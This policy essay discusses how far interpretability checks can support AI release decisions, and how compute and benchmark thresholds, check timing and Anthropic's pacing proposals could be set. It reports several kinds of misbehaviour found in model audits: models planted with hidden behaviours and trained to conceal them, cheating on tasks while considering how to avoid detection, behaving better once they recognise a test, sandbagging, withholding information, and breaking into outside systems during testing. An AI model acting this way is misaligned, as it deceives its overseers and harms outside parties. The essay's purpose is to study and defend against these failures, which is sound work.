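EU regulators could come to expect internal checks without a new law. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adequate safety measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If most leading developers adopted a particular internal check, the AI Office could ask a signatory that skipped it to explain why. The signatory could reply that it had achieved equal or better safety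 more efficiently, since the Code welcomes such alternatives. A developer can also bind itself by writing an internal check into its own safety framework.

### Passing a threshold

A minimum share of the model that researchers must be able to explain would be a poor threshold, although it is the most obvious one. By April 2025, Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so researchers had found perhaps 3% of Sonnet's concepts. A threshold of 50% would have blocked every frontier model of the time. It would also have given little assurance about a model that passed, because the dangerous concepts could be in the unexplained half.

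A better threshold would measure whether assessors can find problems, along the lines of Anthropic's experiment with the planted flaw:

A standard could require an independent team to make 40 copies of the model and secretly train a harmful tendency into 20 of them, such as leaving security holes in one customer's code. The team would give the other 20 a similar amount of harmless training. Assessors would then examine all 40 copies using only internal methods. They would have to identify at least 18 of the 20 harmful copies and wrongly flag no more than two of the others. The assessors would then examine the release model in the same way, and the developer could release it only if they found no harmful tendency.

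This clause tests the assessors' methods before it tests the model, because a clean result means little if the methods would have missed the problem. Even if the assessors detect the planted tendencies in 18 of 20 copies, the sample is so small that the true detection rate could be as low as about 72% at 95% confidence. Planted tendencies may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, and the test doesn't show whether the methods would detect kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

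If the assessors fail the first stage, the developer can't release the model, however safe it is. This would give developers a strong reason to fund interpretability and to build models that are easier to inspect. Sengupta and colleagues favour designs with separable parts and fewer overlapping concepts, and accept that these may be somewhat less capable. But nobody yet knows how to pass the first stage, so the clause would amount to a ban on new frontier models unless the methods improved. Legislators should avoid the clause unless they want such a ban, in which case they should debate it openly.

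The threshold also creates a problem when the assessors find something. The developer will want to retrain the model and try again, and after several rounds the model may have learned to pass the scan. Amodei's comparison with a hidden exam points to this danger. The assessors would need to limit the number of attempts, or keep some methods secret and use them only on the final attempt.

The closest existing proposal is a Federation of American Scientists memo on government purchasing. It recommends that US agencies prefer more interpretable systems for high-stakes uses by counting the lack of understanding as a cost. For example, an agency might add 10% to the price of a system that nobody can explain. A $10 million bid would then count as $11 million and lose to a $10.5 million bid for a more interpretable system. The losing developer could still sell to other customers. According to the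 memo, the preference requires a ranking of how interpretable systems are, which is currently hard to define.

A regulator that wants evidence from a model's internals to affect releases sooner could use it only as grounds for delay. If assessors found an internal sign of deception, and changing that sign also changed the model's behaviour, the developer would have to delay the release until it had explained or fixed the problem. Finding no such sign would not excuse the model from any other test. The regulator could apply this rule with imperfect methods, because the other safety requirements would still apply if assessors missed a problem, and a false alarm would usually only delay the release.

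## How good is interpretability as evidence for a release decision?

Interpretability can already give a developer good reasons to hold a model back, but it can't yet show that a model is safe to release. Its tools have revealed problems in unreleased models that couldn't be seen or explained from the models' outputs alone, including faulty training data and models recognizing tests without saying so. But the same tools often miss flaws that researchers have planted in a model for others to find. The weight a result deserves depends on the method that produced it.

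### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. Training chooses the weights that best separate examples with some property, such as harmful intent, from examples without it. Suppose a model has only three activations and the probe's weights are 2, −1 and 0. Activations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 give a score of 1.5. If the researcher has set the cut-off at 1, the probe flags the text.

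An accurate probe is evidence that the activations contain information about a property, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. A probe also needs labelled examples, so it can find only properties that someone has already thought to look for.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled training examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once, so only a few are active for any one text. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and then give the feature a label, such as "criticism of government".

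Breaking a model's activations into labeled features can support the claim that a certain concept was active at a certain moment, even one nobody was looking for. But the labels may be wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and different teams that mapped the same model got different results. The activations rebuilt from these features are also only approximate and may omit the part that matters.

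In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods on a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts to a model with nine billion parameters and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some prompts used a jailbreak to disguise a harmful request. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. For the final test, the researchers used jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that were new to the detectors.

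The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it handled familiar prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse than probes trained on the originals, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

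The autoencoders did help find mistakes in the data. They revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. Smith and colleagues removed these differences, since the probes might otherwise have learned to detect brackets. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders. However, another 2025 study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could catch such errors about as well.

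A regulator with a specific question should therefore start with a probe. But a probe for intent to misuse a model is easy to train, because a researcher can read a prompt and label it correctly. Deception is harder, because nobody can be sure which of a frontier model's answers are deceptive, so the probe has to learn from staged or planted examples. Cheating on tasks falls in between, since a reviewer can often confirm it from the record of what the model did. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect such cheating in real time from a clear internal signal. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it would be worth having outside researchers replicate the result before a regulator relies on these probes.

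### Steering and translation into text

Researchers use steering to test whether an internal signal affects what the model does. For example, they might subtract the average activations on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that look like tests, which gives a direction that stands for "this is a test". They then add this direction to the activations, or remove it, while the model runs. If the model's behaviour changes as predicted, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the signal probably helps cause the behaviour.

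Steering can also create the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. An assessor shouldn't treat a confession obtained this way as a finding unless the model also shows the fault without steering.

The newest of the main methods translates activations into ordinary language. Anthropic introduced its version, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026. The developer makes three copies of a model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second writes a short explanation of each activation, and the third tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, because an explanation that omits something important should make the activation harder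 to rebuild.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success as one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the text explanations failed to capture 20–40% of the variance.

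Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the explanations were true. The score measures only the rebuilding, so the two copies could in principle learn to use words as a code unrelated to their meaning. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text, then penalise the explaining copy for drifting too far.

The explanations still contain made-up details. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the system might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. An assessor can check a claim about the prompt by reading it, but needs a second method to check a claim about the model's reasoning.

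In one such check, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the explanation already mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model was planning its rhyme. The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is good evidence that the explanation described a real plan, though the steering worked only about half the time.

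### Searching for a planted flaw

A method that works on a rhyme can still fail to find a dangerous tendency. Anthropic tested this more directly in the 2025 exercise that Amodei cited in his essay. Four teams examined a model that others had secretly trained to chase high scores instead of doing its tasks well. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four discovered this objective. An exercise with four teams and one model can't separate the effect of a team's access from that of its skill.

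Later experiments with the same hidden objective show how much access to the training data matters. The objective gave the model dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools had previously helped auditors trace these habits to the training data behind them. The company then had AI auditors play the game without that data. The auditors found the objective in 12–15% of attempts when they could use text translation, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools alone.

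Translation therefore helped a lot, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. An outside assessor who receives a model's weights but not its training data would be in a similar position. A longer search might help. If attempts were independent and each had a 15% chance of success, ten attempts would find the objective at least once about 80% of the time, but the assessor would then have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

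*AuditBench* is a broader test. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Half of the models were trained on example conversations showing their behaviour, and half on documents describing it. All were then trained not to reveal the behaviour.

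An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it could always chat with the model. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
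| Chat, plus a helper that writes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped most with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. In that group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

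The investigator often failed to use what the tools found. In a model that faked its solutions to coding problems, a sparse autoencoder gave a useful clue by picking out features concerning the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. It did better with a model biased against AI regulation, finding the bias in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it. It found the bias in 14 runs with a tool that answers questions about activations in plain language, and in 15 with the best black-box tools.

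The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might get more out of the same tools. The results are therefore better evidence about how to organise an assessment than about the limits of interpretability. An assessor with white-box access but no time to build good prompting tools could do worse than a better-prepared one with only black-box access. But in another 2025 exercise that *AuditBench* cites, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were sandbagging.

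### Internal checks before real releases

Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an early case of a developer checking its safety tests by altering a model's internals. Transformer reports that internal signals for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. The model may therefore have behaved better on tests partly because it had got better at spotting them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers then suppressed such signals, both in staged temptations and in longer conversations with an automated auditor. This increased misbehaviour in some cases.

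This kind of test can provide evidence that ordinary testing can't, but the results are hard to interpret. A model may use the same "suspicious content" signal to recognise both safety tests and real scams. Suppressing that signal might make the model comply with a harmful request because it can no longer detect the problem. The rise in misbehaviour would then overstate how badly the model behaves with real customers. A developer could check for this by suppressing the signal in ordinary conversations that contain a scam and seeing whether the model misses the scam more often.

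Anthropic reported using the suppression test again in another system card. It also monitored internal features to investigate isolated cases in which a model left out concerning information about Anthropic. Ordinary testing had already found these omissions, and interpretability could then help explain whether the model had knowingly withheld the information or overlooked it, which matters for deciding how to fix the problem.

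Text translation also let Anthropic look for thoughts that a model never wrote down. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the explanations showed signs of test recognition 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it. They showed such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but less than 1% of the time in real conversations that users had agreed to share. This difference suggests that the method doesn't just find test recognition everywhere. The signs also became less frequent when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

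The audit of Opus 4.6 also found the cause of an ordinary bug, in which an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model persistently treated the user's first language as Russian. This led researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. They could confirm the diagnosis by looking at the data, which makes this one of the clearest successes for text translation.

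Anthropic used more of these tools on Mythos Preview. In one case the model cheated on a training task, and its translated activations indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. *White-Box Interpretability*, a guide to the model's system card, describes an automated system that flagged training sessions in which the activity of certain features was at the 99th percentile. The flagged sessions included episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The feature's activity helped reviewers find the episode, though its label doesn't mean that the model felt guilt.

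A percentile cut-off is a sensible way to direct reviewers to the strangest sessions, but it can't show how common bad behaviour is, because it picks out about the same share of sessions from a well-behaved model as from a dangerous one. A regulator would need to know how many of the flagged sessions contained misconduct, and how many bad sessions reviewers found in a random sample of the rest.

The more recent cards show that an internal finding may settle little. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far only modestly affected its behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, it measured more internal recognition of tests than in earlier models, but had no good estimate of its effect. Anthropic has become fairly good at detecting that a model recognises a test, but is much less able to tell a regulator what to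 conclude from that.

Other developers may rely on different evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways of studying what models do: fixed tests, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. In one comparison, OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, and developers can tell which only by comparing test results with real use.

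### Anthropic's change of course

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a change of direction by Anthropic's interpretability team. The team used to concentrate on fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. This proved difficult, and over the previous year the team moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text looks more promising, and monitors that Anthropic already runs in production build on such tools. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

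That judgement deserves weight because it comes from the people who build the tools, at a company that has promoted interpretability more than most. It is also a reason against a release rule that would let developers replace other safeguards with an interpretability check that finds no problems.

Lindsey gives a good reason to keep investing in interpretability anyway. Developers now catch much misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will need to examine activations to find reasoning that they could once read.

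Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring the results. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named Anthropic's work on test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 as one of the examples that influenced him.

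Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanation. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that neural networks are much tidier than the field had believed. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons' "poles" (their positive or negative sides) have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this result important but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. Even a complete list of what each neuron does wouldn't show a regulator how billions of connections between neurons combine to produce a decision.

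The amount of computation required is a more immediate obstacle. A natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens (words or word pieces) for every activation it explains. At 300 tokens per explanation, covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens of output. Anthropic says this makes the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Before a release, an assessor could apply it to selected moments, such as when a model decides whether to delete a file, but the assessment would then depend on having selected the right ones.

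### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 1% of models have a serious hidden flaw, and an internal check catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are flawed, and the check catches 90 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 sound models, so about half of the 189 flagged models are flawed. Of the 9,811 models that pass, 10 are flawed, so passing cuts the chance of a flaw from 1% to about 0.1%.

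The 90% figure might come from tests on planted flaws. If the check catches only 30% of flaws that arise naturally, 70 of every 100 flawed models pass, and the chance that a model that passes is flawed falls only to about 0.7%. The developer would get almost the same certificate, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model has no flaw.

The answer also depends on how common flawed models are, which nobody knows. The table adds a case in which one model in five is flawed.

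| Share of models with a flaw | Share of flaws the check catches | Chance that a flagged model is flawed | Chance that a passed model is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 48% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 30% | 23% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 90% | 96% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 88% | 15% |

If one model in five is flawed, a model that passes the better check is still more likely to be flawed than an unchecked model in the first example. A flag is still useful in all four cases. Even in the worst of them, it raises the chance of a flaw from 1% to 23%, which easily justifies a few weeks of investigation.

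Running many checks would make false alarms hard to manage. With 20 frontier releases a year, a single check with a 1% false-alarm rate would delay a sound model about once every five years. But an assessor might run 50 checks, for different kinds of deception, sabotage and hidden loyalty. If each independently had a 1% false-alarm rate, about 40% of sound models would fail at least one. To reduce false alarms, the assessor would have to require stronger evidence before failing a model on any check, and would miss more real flaws as a result.

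Current tests don't supply all the numbers this calculation needs. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so its success rates can't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a sound model. The investigator also gets ten guesses and knows there is something to find. Before a regulator used such a check in release decisions, researchers would need to test it on a mix of flawed and sound models, with the investigator giving a single verdict on each.

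### Why natural flaws may be harder to find

Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training the model further on one subject. This changes a small part of the model, often in ways that are easy to read, so the flaw may stand out. A flaw that develops over months of ordinary training could be spread across many parts of the model and mixed up with useful abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as a reason their models may be easier to audit than real ones.

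Their results also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Across all the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% of the time with models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. Because detection rates can differ this much between two laboratory training methods, a single rate from planted flaws is a poor guide to how often investigators would find a natural one.

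Natural flaws can be as easy to find as planted ones. The investigator reliably found some planted behaviours, such as flattery, just by chatting with the model, and an early version of Opus 4.6 had an equally obvious natural flaw: it answered in the wrong language. Flaws are harder to find when the model rarely shows them or has a reason to hide them, which is also when a regulator would most want an internal check.

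Developers could make the tests more realistic by keeping old versions of models in which serious flaws arose on their own. They could give these to assessors who don't know the history, together with versions in which they had fixed the flaw. The early version of Opus 4.6 would be a good, harmless candidate. The collection would contain only flaws that somebody had found, so the detection rate would probably still be too high, but it would be a better estimate than one based entirely on planted flaws.

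### Training against the check

Retraining a model that fails a check may cure the flaw or only hide it, and the check can't tell the difference.

In the first example, the check caught 90 flawed models. Suppose their developers retrain all 90 until they pass, and this fixes 60 but only hides the flaw in the other 30. The check also missed 10 flawed models. If every sound model eventually passes too, 40 of the 10,000 released models are flawed, or 0.4%. Checking has more than halved the original risk, but a regulator who assumes that only 0.1% of models that pass are flawed would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

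*AuditBench* offers indirect evidence that training can weaken internal checks even when it doesn't target them. Its stronger training against confession targeted only what the models wrote. But after that training, white-box tools went from raising the investigator's success rate by 6.7 percentage points to lowering it by 3.5 on models that had learned from documents. A company that trains its model not to make embarrassing admissions might unintentionally make it harder to inspect in the same way.

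A developer can also defeat a check without retraining, by checking several versions of a model and releasing one that passes. If every version is flawed and the check catches each with 90% probability, the chance that at least one of five passes is 41%, assuming the results are independent. A standard should therefore require developers to report every version they checked and every result, not only the result for the version they release.

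Researchers who work on AI control design safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its developer. They usually assume that interpretability methods of this sort don't work at all, according to a commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum. They rely on facts that are harder to train away, mainly that a model can't do a certain thing. For example, a developer can keep a coding agent off the internet and have reviewers approve its changes. An internal check could then alert the reviewers to suspicious work, and a missed warning wouldn't by itself give the agent internet access.

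## Which models should be covered, and when should the check take place?

Training compute is the best first filter for choosing which models a standard should cover, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it misses dangerous models trained with little compute, so a law also needs a test of what a model can do. A check just before release is useful, but it comes too late to prevent harm from models that the developer's staff are already using.

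### Computing power and company size

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of model parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations to train, which is the threshold in the EU AI Act. The three state laws set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Leading models now take about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

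Regulators can check a model's training compute against records of chips and running time, but training compute is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in a little over two years, and below 10²⁵ in a little over four. Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, which can greatly improve its results.

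Thresholds for revenue or research spending spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines the two kinds of threshold. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The table applies this clause and the existing laws to five invented cases, assuming each company offers its model in the EU.

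| Developer and model | State laws | Anthropic's clause | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company with $20 billion in AI revenue; model of 10²⁷ operations | Full duties | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion on research; 5 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with $100 million in revenue that spends $600 million on research; 2 × 10²⁶ | Basic duties | Not covered | Covered |
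| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue, $100 million of it from AI, that spends $700 million on AI research; 2 × 10²⁶ | Full duties | Not covered | Covered |
| The first company again, with a small model of 5 × 10²⁴ | Not covered | Not covered | Only if the Commission designates it |

The spending test improves on the state laws because it covers a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. But the clause leaves out the start-up, even though its model used twenty times the compute in the clause's own threshold. It also leaves out the retailer because it counts only revenue from AI.

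David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that a threshold of 10²⁵ is too low, since leading models take about a hundred times as much compute, and that compliance costs would favour established companies. In an October post, he warned that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is reasonable against a compute threshold on its own, but much weaker against the June clause, which imposes no duties on a start-up with modest revenue and spending, however large its model.

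### Cheap, copied and modified models

A developer can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model gains some of the larger one's abilities for a fraction of the compute. If the large model took 10²⁷ operations to train and the small one takes 5 × 10²⁴, the small one falls below every threshold in the table.

Counting the compute used to generate the answers would change little. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token needs about 4 × 10²³ operations to generate a trillion tokens, which is only 4% of the lower threshold. Counting the large model's whole training run would make the law too broad, because it would then cover any hobbyist who trains a small model on a chatbot's answers.

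Anthropic's framework treats distillation mainly as theft. Developers would monitor for unauthorised distillation and could report it to a government agency and to each other. These reports could alert the agency to a capable copy, but whoever made the copy would have no duties unless they met the thresholds themselves.

Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less compute. Someone might remove a model's refusals with 10²² operations, or 0.001% of the 10²⁷ used to train the original. The state laws count later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting one training run into two. Lawmakers also have to decide who is responsible when a different company does the fine-tuning. It makes sense to hold the original developer responsible if it published the weights knowing that users could remove the safeguards. If a second company adds a dangerous ability,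 for example by training the model on virology data, that company should have to assess it.

The framework acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train. It would have an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year, and it suggests that a capability threshold may make sense "over time". But there is a good case for including a capability test from the start. Article 51 of the EU AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if it is as capable as those above it. A US agency could run a short set of tests on any widely used model, whatever it cost to train. If the model performed as well as one that had already needed special safeguards, its developer would have to carry out the full assessment.

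### Public benchmarks and secret thresholds

A regulator can apply a benchmark threshold even when a developer reveals nothing about its training or finances. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model is 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index of general ability, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to regulation. A US agency can download the model and test it, even though it can't audit Moonshot's computers.

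Benchmarks can't be run on a model before it is trained, so they can't trigger legal duties that apply before training. A misleadingly low score also does more damage when it decides whether the law covers a model than in a release test, because a model that underperforms on purpose would avoid all further scrutiny. A coverage benchmark should therefore have a low cut-off, and someone other than the developer should run it.

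The June 2026 executive order uses a secret threshold for cyber capabilities. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that it is secret because a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, and that researchers and smaller companies cannot learn how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. Even some developers may not know the threshold if their staff lack security clearance.

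Hickok's objection is strong because the case for secrecy applies mainly to the test questions. Officials could keep those classified and still publish the kinds of tasks they test and the list of models over the threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing a model's early users to punish companies in conflict with the administration. A secret threshold adds to that worry because outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike.

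### Release dates or regular reports

Release is a convenient time for a safety assessment because companies already test their models and write system cards then. But staff are also under the most pressure to finish at that point. If a launch requires a safety report, managers will want the report on time even if it is poor, and safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to write it.

A release check also misses risks from internal use. A company's staff may use a model for months before customers do, often with fewer restrictions on the model and with valuable code available to it. During that time, someone can steal the model, and it can help build its successor. A strict rule that covers only releases would also give companies a reason to keep their strongest models to themselves.

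Accidents in 2026 show that this concern is real. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing had not yet been released, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins during cybersecurity tests of models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Testing earlier wouldn't have prevented these accidents, because the tests themselves caused the harm, so the developer has to check its containment before it starts testing.

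Alternatively, companies could report on every important model on fixed dates, whether or not they are about to launch one. Anthropic's framework would require a public risk report at least every six months, covering all models that outsiders can use and any "substantially riskier" ones that the company uses internally. The state laws already require summaries of internal risks about every three months, but those stay confidential.

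The weakness of reporting every six months is that if staff start using a new model the day after a report, the public may hear nothing about it for six months. That is acceptable if progress is slow enough for the assessment of one model to apply to the next. To be safe, a company could make its safeguards strong enough for the most capable model it expects to build before the next report. This would stop working if AI research sped up so much that nobody could predict that model's capabilities.

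Reports can also lack substance. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify them tightly enough to stop a company from gaming them. thezvi's example is Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with California's law while keeping its separate Responsible Scaling Policy.

The best argument for a release check is that everyone can see when a release happens. The company also has to settle on a version of the model, and because it wants to launch, it can't put off the assessment forever. Internal use is much harder to define, since it can range from one researcher trying an unfinished model for an hour to thousands of copies writing code for a week. A workable rule could require an assessment before a model first runs for more than a day without human approval, or before it can change the code that trains other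 models. The company's records would show both events, but an outsider would need access to them.

A release can be gradual. For example, Anthropic has offered Mythos Preview through an early-access programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's framework would require a system card only when a model goes on "general access", so a company could delay the card by keeping a powerful model in limited preview.

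| When the check happens | What it could still prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Theft of a model that the company isn't ready to protect | Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist |
| Before internal use | Sabotage or break-ins by agents working for the company | Outsiders can't see when internal use begins |
| Before release | Misuse by customers | Staff have to finish the work before a launch |
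| Every three or six months | Risks that build up across several models | A new model can go unreported for months |

Each check covers a gap left by another, so a law could reasonably require all four. To limit the work, a developer could reuse results from one check in the next if the model and its safeguards hadn't changed.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, moves much of the checking to an earlier stage. It outlines US legislation for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles, which Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*:

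1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks before they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.
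4. **A speed limit.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators can stop companies from training or deploying models that cross set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

An assessment done before training can't measure the new model's behaviour, but it can check whether the company is ready, for example whether it can protect the weights from theft and monitor what the model does. The company would then have to repeat the assessment before internal use, when there is a model to test.

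The speed limit is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Amodei thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon. The wait would give researchers time to study a new model before it shapes the next one. The regulator could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

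Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, so these limits are close to its recent pace, although some of those versions might not qualify as much more capable. The rule would therefore do more to prevent a sudden acceleration than to slow companies below their current pace. It also wouldn't limit how much each generation could improve.

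The wait would be hard to enforce. Someone would have to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities", a judgement that companies have found difficult to make about their own models. Safety research would probably be exempt, but some work, such as cleaning up training data, can make the next model both better behaved and more capable. An inspector would have to read internal records to see what staff had used the model for.

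### What Anthropic has done, and why critics want a ban

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. It could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It also reports fixing over 18,000 security problems in its systems.

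Anthropic is trying out a version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety teams can use it once the company has cleared it for internal work. This is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants in law, and would allow up to 26 generations a year. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei describes the company's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

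A six-week delay is a real disadvantage when leading US companies are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects and expects to make up part of the delay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Customers can see whether the company has released a model, but not when pretraining starts or what staff use a model for in its first two weeks. They have to take Anthropic's word for much of this. A law would need inspectors to check the same things at every company.

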